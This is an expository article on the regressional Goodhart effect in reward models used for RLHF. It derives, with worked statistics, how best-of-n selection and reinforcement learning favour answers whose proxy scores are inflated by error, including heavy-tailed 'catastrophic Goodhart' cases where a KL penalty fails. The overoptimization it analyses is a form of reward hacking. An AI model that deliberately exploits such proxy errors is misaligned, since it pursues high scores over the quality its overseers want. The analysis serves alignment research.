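# The regressional Goodhart effect in reward models, and what accuracy fails to measure

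## Goodhart's law, proxies and reward models

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and a school that promotes teachers based on their pupils' marks assumes that higher marks reflect more learning. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become a less reliable guide once people act on it. The regressional Goodhart effect is the part of this problem caused by measurement error alone. The option with the highest score on an imperfect measure tends to be one whose score was raised by error, so its true value is on average lower than its score.

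The effect matters in AI because developers use reward models to train language models. A reward model is a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, that scores any answer. The score is a proxy for quality and contains errors, and training strongly optimizes the language model for high scores.

### Origins in monetary policy

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, central banks began to target measures of the money supply in the early 1970s in order to control inflation. Each country chose the measure that had most steadily tracked nominal incomes (incomes not adjusted for inflation). By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and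 bust could explain some of this, but oddly, the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, quote the law's original wording, which says that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart meant it half as a joke and based it on only limited observations. He later said, in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

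The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. This version applies to much more than money supply. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska illustrate this sort of failure with a famous, perhaps apocryphal, Soviet cartoon of the 1950s in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one enormous nail.

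### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different kinds of failure. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in December 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined them more precisely in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and so keeps the states of the world where M is above some threshold.

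In the regressional case, the metric is the goal plus random noise. The student with the top mark in a class of a hundred is probably good and probably also had a lucky day, so she would most likely score a little lower on a resit.

Extremal failures happen when selection leads to cases where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. Someone who learned on ordinary days how measured wind relates to damage will misjudge the damage from a storm beyond the gauge's range.

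A causal failure occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher who raises the grades in the register improves the metric without teaching the students anything.

Adversarial failures occur when other people, who have aims of their own, respond to the metric. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it.

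Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal kinds, without anyone intervening in the system or cheating. In practice the four kinds often occur together. A language model trained against a reward model can easily show both the regressional and extremal kinds, favouring answers that the reward model happens to overrate and drifting towards answers unlike any that people compared.

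### Is the regressional kind really Goodhart's law?

There is a decent case that the regressional effect isn't really an instance of Goodhart's law. It looks like ordinary regression to the mean, which statisticians have known about since Francis Galton compared the heights of parents and their children in the nineteenth century. Extreme measurements are partly due to chance, which is unlikely to recur to the same degree. Suppose students' marks are the sum of their ability and independent, normally distributed noise. A student with a higher mark then still has higher expected ability, even at the top of the class, and selecting students by their marks doesn't make the marks a less accurate measure than they already were.

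Goodhart's own later work supports the critics here. Hennessy and Goodhart model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to clean data and publishes it. Future applicants (for credit, say) then alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, to get a better prediction. In the simplest version, the statistician uses ridge regression, which caps the sum of the squared coefficients at some value t. If the cost of manipulation rises with its square, at the same rate c for every input, each prediction is too high by t/c, or half a point when t = 2 and c = 4. This bias comes from people responding to incentives, and random noise in the outcomes plays no part in it. It shrinks toward zero as manipulation becomes more expensive. Hood and Piotrowska likewise attribute the effect, at least in part, to changed incentives for reporting the numbers. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote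 that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed".

The main reason to keep the regressional effect as a category is that it occurs with every inexact metric, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four Goodhart effects. It occurs even when a regulator faces no cheating and understands the causal structure perfectly. Before blaming a disappointing result on gaming, an analyst therefore has to work out how large a shortfall error alone would have caused.

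The regressional effect may also explain some of what happened in Goodhart's monetary example. The central banks picked whichever measure had the steadiest record, and the steadiest of several records is partly luck. Some deterioration was therefore to be expected even if no bank or borrower had changed their behaviour, but Goodhart's account does not show how much.

The critics are right about the history, and the name is a bit misleading. For reward models, the name matters less than the mechanism, because a reward model has errors even before anyone games it.

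### How developers make a reward model

Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the procedure into three steps: collect human judgements of a model's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates those judgements, and optimise the language model to score well with the reward model. This is very convenient because people only have to recognise a good answer, without having to write down what makes it good.

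For a chatbot, the judgements are usually comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the one they prefer, which yields a preference pair. Developers then typically take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score.

It isn't obvious how to learn a number from a pile of choices. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

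P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when the gap is 3.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

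The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 73%, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, nothing in the training ties the scores for one prompt to the scores for another.

Errors get into the scores at two points. The first is human judgement, which is a proxy for quality and sometimes a poor one. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also describe a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using the approval of people watching a flat image of the scene. It learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, because on the screen that looked the same as reaching for it. The second is extrapolation, because the reward model learns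 from a limited number of pairs and has to generalize to every answer a language model might produce.

Researchers use the term gold reward for the true quality of an answer, as opposed to the reward model's score. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so in synthetic experiments researchers replace human judgement with a fixed model and treat its score as the gold reward. This lets them measure the gap between proxy and goal exactly, although the goal is artificial.

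### Optimising against the score

The language model being optimised is called the policy. A policy can be thought of as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. If it is asked the same question many times, it produces different answers, some often and some rarely. Optimising the policy moves probability towards answers with high scores.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to select outputs with a reward model. It draws n answers from the language model, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, and no one in the process has a motive to cheat. This closely resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator with a noisy metric, so best-of-n is a good setting for studying the regressional effect.

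Reinforcement learning changes the language model instead. Over many rounds, the model, called the policy, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, because without it the policy can end up producing strange text that the reward model scores highly.

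The usual yardstick for straying is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a starting policy π₀ and an optimised policy π it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. If the starting policy gives two answers with probability 50% each and the optimised policy gives them with 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. A policy that hasn't moved has a divergence of zero.

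For best-of-n sampling, the divergence from the starting policy is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each equal increase in divergence takes many more samples than the one before. Researchers can use divergence to compare how the gold reward changes under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, although two policies with the same divergence may differ from the starting policy in quite different ways.

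### Pairwise accuracy

The standard test of a reward model before optimisation starts is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Developers measure it on preference pairs held out from the reward model's training. If the preferred answer gets the higher score in 720 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 72%, compared with 50% on average for random guessing.

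Accuracy became the default because it is easy to measure and to compare across reward models. The test needs only two scores per pair and the preference labels that the developer has already paid for to train the reward model. Scores have no fixed zero or unit, but accuracy depends only on which of two scores is larger, so reward models from different teams can be placed in one ranking.

A direct test would take far more work. The developer would have to optimise a policy against each candidate reward model, collect fresh answers from each policy, and pay people to judge them. With twenty candidates, that means twenty rounds of optimisation and twenty rounds of judging before the developer can choose a reward model, a choice they wanted to make before training began.

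Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model correctly orders two answers in previously collected pairs. Every pair counts equally, however large or small the gap between the two scores. Optimisation, however, selects for the highest-scoring answers among those that nobody has yet compared. A developer who prefers a reward model with 75% accuracy to one with 72% is assuming that better ordering of the old pairs carries over to this search and produces a better policy.

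## Why the selected option is worse than its score

A very simple model of a noisy proxy is enough to derive the regressional effect. Write the score of an answer as

proxy = X + Z,

where X is the answer's true value and Z is noise, the amount by which the score misses that value. Assume that Z is independent of X, so good answers are no more likely to get a lucky score than bad ones. Assume also that Z averages zero, so the scores have no general tilt up or down. Real errors are rarely this well behaved. Under these assumptions, someone who picks an answer at random and looks up its score will find the score right on average.

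The answer with the highest score tends to be worse than its score. The score is the answer's true quality, X, plus an error, Z, so picking the highest X + Z favours high values of Z as well as high values of X.

### The optimizer's curse

The effect is easiest to see when the options don't differ at all. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst choosing among three alternatives that are all worth exactly zero. The analyst's estimate of each has an independent, normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

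If the analyst repeated the study many times, the errors on each alternative would still average zero. But that average includes the unlucky errors, and the analyst discards most of those by rejecting the alternatives they belong to. Each time, the analyst acts only on the estimate with the luckiest error.

The more options there are, the more likely it is that one has a large error in its favor. In Smith and Winkler's calculations, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two equal options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty.

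Equal options are the worst case, but the curse doesn't depend on them, or on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that takes two lines. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(w) − value(w) ≥ estimate(w) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b).

The left-hand side is the disappointment, and the right-hand side is the error on b. The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the second because w has the highest estimate. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error on b averages zero, and the average disappointment is at least zero. It is zero only if the truly best option is selected every time.

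Differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They repeated the simulation with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and in 2006 reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 for Δ = 1 and 0.05 for Δ = 2. After a reader found a mistake in the simulation, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised these figures to 0.54 and 0.21. The old figures still appear in some places, including Ben-Haim's notes. Even at Δ = 2, where the analyst picks the right option 92% of the time, the selected option's true value is on average about a fifth of a standard deviation below its estimate.

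Shared errors bias the winner's score much less than independent ones. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the winner's is too high as often as it is too low, so the bias disappears. In a reward model, an error common to all the answers to a prompt can't affect which answer wins, so only the part of the error that varies between answers produces the curse.

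In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of how well the decisions will turn out, not the decisions themselves. In earlier work, he and two co-authors studied a decision tree with many branches and a choice between two options on each. An analyst who picks the option with the higher estimate on every branch, then averages those estimates, systematically overestimates the value of the whole tree.

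Best-of-n sampling has the same structure, with prompts as the branches. A developer who averages the winning scores over ten thousand prompts gets a very precise average, but it is still too high, because adding prompts reduces the random error from the choice of prompts without reducing the selection bias.

The idea predates Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse*, which cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding and a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on biased revenue estimates for investment projects. In auctions it is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the lot's value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the everyday examples of supermarket queues that move more slowly than expected and second dates that are less exciting than the first.

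### How much of a high score is real

In Smith and Winkler's first example, the selected option's whole advantage is noise. Usually part of the advantage is real, and the X + Z model can show how much.

If X and Z have the same distribution, centred on zero, then by symmetry each contributes half the score on average. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2.

When the variances differ, the part that varies more tends to contribute more. Let X have variance σ² and Z variance τ², both normal with mean zero. The shrinkage factor is

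k = σ² / (σ² + τ²),

the variance of true value divided by the variance of the score. The claim is that

E[X | proxy = c] = k · c,

or in words, that answers with a score of c have an average true value of k times c.

To prove it, write S for the score X + Z and look at what remains of X after subtracting kS. Call the remainder R = X − kS. The covariance of X with S is σ², because Z is independent of X, and the variance of S is σ² + τ². So the covariance of R with S is

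σ² − k(σ² + τ²) = σ² − σ² = 0.

R and S are both sums of multiples of the same two independent normal variables. For such sums, zero covariance implies independence, which isn't true of variables in general. R is therefore independent of the score, so it averages zero whatever the score is. Since X = kS + R, the average of X at a score of c is kc.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state the identity for reward models in a slightly more general form, in which X and Z need not average zero:

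E[X | proxy = c] = E[X] + k · (c − E[X] − E[Z]).

The formula quantifies regression to the mean. Suppose students' abilities average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and exam luck has a standard deviation of 5. Then k = 100/125 = 0.8. A student who scores 85 is 25 points above average. On average, 20 of those points come from ability and 5 from luck, so her expected mark in a resit is 80. Gao and colleagues interpret the formula as a division of optimisation effort between raising true quality and selecting for noise, in proportion to their variances.

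### When the noise is small and bounded

The proof above assumes that the noise is normal. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for other noise distributions, provided that X is normal and the noise never differs from its mean by more than a small amount δ.

For example, suppose the true value X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. An answer that scores 2 then has a true value of 1.9 or 2.1. Values near 1.9 are about 1.49 times as common as values near 2.1, because the bell curve is falling there. The answer therefore has about a 60% chance of being a 1.9 that the noise raised and a 40% chance of being a 2.1 that the noise lowered, so its average noise is +0.0197. The shrinkage formula, with noise variance τ² = 0.01, gives 0.0198.

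The general proof does this for every possible value of the noise at once. Take both means as zero, and let f be the density of X, the height of its bell curve. For an answer with score c to have noise z, its true value must be c − z, so the weight on that possibility is proportional to f(c − z). Because z is small, a straight line is a good approximation to the curve near c:

f(c − z) ≈ f(c) − z · f′(c).

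Averaging z with these weights gives an expected noise of −τ² · f′(c)/f(c). For a normal density, f′(c)/f(c) is −c/σ², so the expected noise is about cτ²/σ² and the expected true value is about c(1 − τ²/σ²). For small τ², this expected true value is almost the same as kc. With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.01, 1 − τ²/σ² is 0.9900 and k is 0.9901.

The effect depends on the noise only through its variance. It arises because the bell curve slopes downward above the average, so there are always more answers slightly below a given value than slightly above it.

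The result holds for a fixed score as δ shrinks towards zero, but it can fail for extremely high scores. In the toy example, the formula gives a shortfall of about 0.2 at a score of 20, which is impossible because the noise never exceeds 0.1. This hardly matters here, since a score of 20 is 20 standard deviations from the mean, but when errors are larger, the shape of the noise distribution can change the outcome completely.

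### The best of a hundred answers

Suppose a developer uses best-of-n sampling with n = 100. The answers' true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's noise is also normal with variance 1.

The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. If F(v) is the chance that one standard normal draw falls below v, the chance that all n draws do is F(v)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest draw, whose mean is 2.51 when n = 100. The winner's score therefore averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

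With equal variances, k is one half, so the winner's true value averages 1.77. The formula applies to a winner because the developer selects on scores alone and the remainder R is independent of the scores. Once the score is known, the number of competing answers doesn't change the expected true value. A larger n matters only because it raises the winning score, and on average half of that score is noise.

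A selector that could see the true values would pick an answer worth 2.51 on average. The same calculation for other values of n gives the following.

| Answers drawn (n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Perfect selector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

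True value rises with n throughout the table, although each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before. It must rise because it is a fixed positive fraction of the winning score, which also rises with n. In this model the fraction is one half, so selection helps half as much as the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues draw a test from this. If the regressional effect is the only one at work and the noise meets the assumptions above, gold reward must rise with the proxy score, so a fall in gold reward is a sign that one of those conditions doesn't hold.

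The winner at n = 100 has a true value 1.77 below its own score and 0.73 below what a perfect selector would have found. In general, a fraction k of the apparent gain is real, and the developer gets a fraction √k of the perfect selector's gain. With k = 0.5 those fractions are 50% and 71%, so a proxy that scores the winner far too high can still be quite useful for choosing.

These are averages, and the true values of answers with the same score vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.71. That is small compared with the gap between the score and the average true value, so an answer that scores 3.55 has less than a 1% chance of being as good as its score.

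A noisier reward model also gives its winners higher scores. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, the winner's average score at n = 100 rises from 3.55 to 5.61 because the scores are more spread out, but its average true value falls from 1.77 to 1.12. A developer who compared the two reward models by their winners' scores would choose the worse model.

### Shrinking the scores

If the shortfall is predictable, it should be possible to subtract it. This is Smith and Winkler's remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true values, along with a description of how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then combines these with the estimates, and the analyst ranks the options by the resulting averages. In the normal case the whole procedure amounts to pulling each score towards the prior average:

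corrected score = average + k · (score − average).

When every option is equally noisy, k is the same for all. The correction then brings the scores closer together without changing their order, so the analyst makes the same choice but has a more realistic estimate of its value.

When some options are noisier than others, correcting for noise can change which one to choose. Suppose that true values have mean 0 and variance 1, option A scores 2.0 with a noise variance of 0.25, and option B scores 2.6 with a noise variance of 1. A's shrinkage factor is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and B's is 1/2 = 0.5, so their corrected scores are 1.6 and 1.3. The analyst should choose A, unless B's score rises above 3.2.

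Ignoring this can lead to much worse choices when there are many options. Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers, fifty fairly precisely (noise variance 0.25) and fifty very imprecisely (noise variance 4), with true values distributed as before. The highest score averages 5.03 among the imprecise fifty and 2.51 among the precise fifty, so best-of-n sampling nearly always picks from the imprecise group. The top-scoring answer in that group has an average true value of about 1.0, compared with about 2.0 for the top-scoring answer in the precise group. Real reward models may well have this problem, since their noise is probably larger for answers unlike most of their training data.

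The corrected scores stay unbiased even when the analyst picks the option with the highest one. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that the correction only produces a new batch of estimates, from which the analyst again picks the highest. Smith and Winkler's answer, which another commenter quotes, is that "the key issue here is proper conditioning". The original estimates are unbiased for a given true value, so an option worth 2 gets an estimate of 2 on average. But the analyst knows only the estimates, and the corrected scores are unbiased given those. Options with a corrected score of 2 are therefore worth 2 on average. This also holds for the option with the highest corrected score, because the analyst chooses it using only information that the correction has already taken into account.

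That guarantee depends on using the right distributions, and Ben-Haim objects that it isn't clear where they are supposed to come from. Suppose the analyst in the best-of-100 example believes that the noise variance is 0.25 when it is really 1. The analyst then multiplies the winning score of 3.55 by 0.8 and expects 2.84. The true average is still 1.77, so more than half of the disappointment remains after the correction.

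Sometimes we can estimate the prior from the scores themselves. A third commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box gives the number of coins plus an error, which is the difference between two dice rolls. For one box, labelled 50, the dice have a single side, so the label is exact. For the other nine, the dice have twenty sides, and the labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine hold 45 coins, so even the box labelled 60 holds fewer than the box labelled 50.

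Someone who knew about the dice could have worked out that the box labelled 60 was a bad bet. The difference between two twenty-sided dice has a variance of 66.5. The nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, so real differences between the boxes account for only about 5 of it, and k is about 0.07. The labels average 48.6, and shrinking 60 towards that average gives 49.4, just below the certain 50. With only nine boxes this is a rough estimate, and the narrow margin in favour of the right choice is partly luck. Still, the calculation needs no information beyond the labels except the noise variance.

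Companies that run thousands of online experiments face this problem in practice, because they often use the same experiment to choose a change and to report its effect. Mudd et al. (2025) note that the bias grows with the sampling noise and the selection threshold, and is worse when the true effect is small. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, partly to make the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

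The noise variance of a reward model, τ², is hard to estimate. The developer can measure the variance of the scores, which is σ² + τ², but can't tell from the scores alone how much of it is noise. One option is to have people carefully judge a sample of the answers. Another is to score the same answers with a second reward model. If the two models' errors were independent, the covariance of their scores would equal σ². But reward models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes, and the developer would then count the shared mistakes as true value and shrink the scores too little.

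Treating a reward model's score as X + Z assumes that its error is unrelated to the true value, as it might be for an exam. But a reward model is a fitted predictor, and fitting already shrinks some scores toward the average, since that is the best prediction when an answer's features carry little information about its quality. If answers at every score were worth that score on average, best-of-n winners would be as good on average as their scores indicate, though still worse than a perfect selector's choices. Developers can't rely on this at the very top of the range, where the reward model has had few examples to learn from, so the X + Z model is best treated as a baseline for how much effect error alone can have.

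A simpler fix, which needs no prior, is to measure the winner again. If the second measurement has an independent error that averages zero, it gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's true value, because that error played no part in the selection. For a language model, this could mean asking people to judge the selected answers again. This corrects the estimate but doesn't change the answers.

### Is the effect avoidable?

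Manheim and Garrabrant write in their joint paper that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", while *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that "should be avoidable". The two claims are mostly compatible. Manheim accepts Garrabrant's point that the effect is inevitable when someone optimises a fixed, imperfect metric without limit, but he argues that designers can avoid this situation. They can limit how hard a system optimises, for instance by having it settle for a good enough option, or they can keep correcting the metric through human oversight.

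Limiting optimisation is a poor remedy for the regressional effect alone. In the example with equal variances, drawing 10 answers instead of 100 reduces the gap between score and true value from 1.77 to 1.09, but it also reduces the selected answer's true value from 1.77 to 1.09. Limiting optimisation makes much more sense against extremal failures, where further optimisation can do harm, and Manheim's argument is stronger for those.

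Correcting the metric works better. If fresh human feedback reduced the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the highest-scoring of 100 answers would have an average true value of 2.24 instead of 1.77, and its average score would drop from 3.55 to 2.80. The gap between score and true value would be much smaller, but it would remain as long as the metric had any noise.

Garrabrant is right that as long as raw scores contain independent noise, the winner's score will be too high on average, however careful the developer is. But Manheim is also right that developers don't have to take raw scores at face value. A developer who knows the variances expects the highest-scoring of 100 answers to be worth 1.77, and on average it is. If the scores are equally noisy, no correction can recover the 0.73 by which that answer falls short of a perfect selector's choice, because the shortfall comes from the reward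 model sometimes ranking the wrong answer first.

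## How the shape of the noise changes the outcome

With normal noise, a fixed share of every gain in score is real, so harder selection always helps. Other kinds of noise can break this pattern, even when they are independent of true value and symmetric around zero. We can see how by keeping the true value X normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and changing only the noise Z.

### Three kinds of noise

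A single identity covers all the cases. Let φ be the density of true value (the bell curve), g the density of the noise and p the density of the scores. An answer with score c and noise z has true value c − z, so

p(c) = ∫ φ(c − z) g(z) dz.

The slope of the bell curve at x is −x · φ(x), so differentiating gives

p′(c) = −∫ (c − z) φ(c − z) g(z) dz.

This integral is the average true value of answers with score c, multiplied by p(c). Therefore

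E[X | proxy = c] = −p′(c) / p(c).

The right-hand side is the proportional rate at which scores become rarer as c rises. If scores of 10.1 are about 10% rarer than scores of 10, an answer that scores 10 has an expected true value of about 1.

If the noise is normal with variance τ², the scores are normal with variance 1 + τ², and the rate is c/(1 + τ²). This is the shrinkage formula again, and the rate grows in proportion to c.

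**Laplace noise.** The Laplace distribution looks like two exponential curves placed back to back. Its density is g(z) = e^(−|z|/b)/(2b), where b sets the width. When the score c is high, nearly all answers have a true value x below c, and for them g(c − x) is e^(−c/b) · e^(x/b)/(2b). Only the first factor depends on c, so p(c) falls as e^(−c/b), at a constant rate of 1/b.

The Cauchy density, 1/(π(1 + z²)), looks much like a bell curve in the middle but falls very slowly further out. At a high score c, the density p(c) is roughly 1/(πc²) and its slope is roughly −2/(πc³). The density's rate of decline relative to its height is therefore about 2/c, which shrinks to zero as c grows.

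The table gives the expected true value for normal noise with variance 1, Laplace noise with b = 1 and Cauchy noise with the density above.

| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

At a score of 1, the three proxies are almost equally good. At a score of 10, the answer is extraordinary with one proxy, fairly good with another and barely better than average with the third. A developer who had checked the proxies only on ordinary answers would have had little warning of this difference.

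The outcome depends on whether an extreme score is more likely to come from high quality or a large error. With normal noise, an error of 11 is about 36,000 times rarer than an error of 10, so an extreme score most likely comes from moderate amounts of both quality and error. With Laplace noise, an error of 11 is 37% as common as an error of 10, and this ratio is the same for each further unit of error. Each further unit of quality, however, is rarer relative to the one before, so beyond some point all of the additional score comes from error. With Cauchy noise, an error of 11 is 83% as common as an error of 10. An extreme score is then so likely to come from a single enormous error that it is almost no evidence about quality.

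Cauchy noise has such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance, but the result doesn't depend on this. If the noise density falls as 1/z^β, the same calculation gives an expected true value of β/c. Noise that falls as 1/z⁴ therefore also brings the expected true value back to average, even though its variance is finite.

### Light and heavy tails

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explained this behaviour for general distributions, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) published the proofs. They call the distribution of Z heavy-tailed if the chance that Z exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(Z > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Cauchy noise is heavy-tailed by this definition, and normal and Laplace noise are light-tailed.

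The negative theorem covers noise that is independent of true value and subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Noise is subexponential if, when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. If the tail of true value is also lighter than the tail of the noise by more than a linear factor, then the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. This is called catastrophic Goodhart. It happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. An answer with true value x passes a threshold t if its noise exceeds t − x, and for large t that chance is almost the same whether x is −2 or 2, so passing gives almost no information about x.

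The positive theorem requires P(Z > t + 1)/P(Z > t) to go to zero as t grows, as it does for normal or bounded noise. An answer with one more unit of true value is then far more likely to pass a high threshold. If the noise is independent of true value and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected answers rises without limit as the threshold rises. Neither theorem covers Laplace noise. If that noise has scale b, one more unit of true value multiplies the chance of passing by e^(1/b) at every threshold.

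The outcome also depends on the tail of the true value. If that tail is heavier than the error's by enough, extreme scores mostly indicate extreme quality. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore less worrying in a field where a few answers are enormously better than the rest.

These results describe limits, but true value can start to fall well before then. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 candidates. Where the noise had a finite standard deviation, they made the standard deviation of true value twice as large. With normal noise, the winner's true value kept rising. With log-normal noise or noise from a Student t distribution (bell-shaped, with power-law tails), it rose and then declined, with the decline starting at roughly a hundred to a thousand candidates in five of six combinations. With Lévy noise, which has even heavier tails, selection never noticeably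 raised true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same three patterns. With a normal goal and normal noise, the expected value of the goal kept rising as selection became stricter. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, it levelled off under exponential noise, and under power-law noise it rose and then fell back to the average. In the power-law case, the decline starts when the fraction selected is about as small as the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the goal's. So a proxy with a 0.99 correlation with the goal isn't safe for selecting less than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. This rule applies only to bounded goals. When they gave the goal a power-law tail as well, the decline began only after far stricter selection.

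In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) judge a proxy mainly by its correlation with the goal among the top scorers, which can mislead. With normal noise, that correlation also fades to zero, but the expected true value keeps rising, so they call this case benign.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers hope that penalising KL divergence from the starting policy will keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail badly when the scores of the starting policy's answers are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy has an average score above the target and a divergence below the limit.

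The proof constructs such a policy by making very high scores slightly more common. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1, the average score is 1.5. Scores above 1,000 have a one-in-a-billion chance and average 1,500. Raising that chance to 1%, while leaving everything else in proportion, adds 15 to the overall average, with a divergence of only about 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds 15, with a divergence of 0.0024.

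This works because the divergence multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of how much that probability has grown. Further out, the new probability shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows. With exponential tails, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), the logarithm grows as fast as the new probability shrinks. The same two changes then each add about 10 to the average score, with a divergence of about 10 both times.

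The result carries over to language models because a reward model scores the finished text, and for any distribution over finished texts there is a policy that produces it. The result holds even if errors depend on quality. If true value is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the starting policy has almost the same average true value, even though its score can be arbitrarily high.

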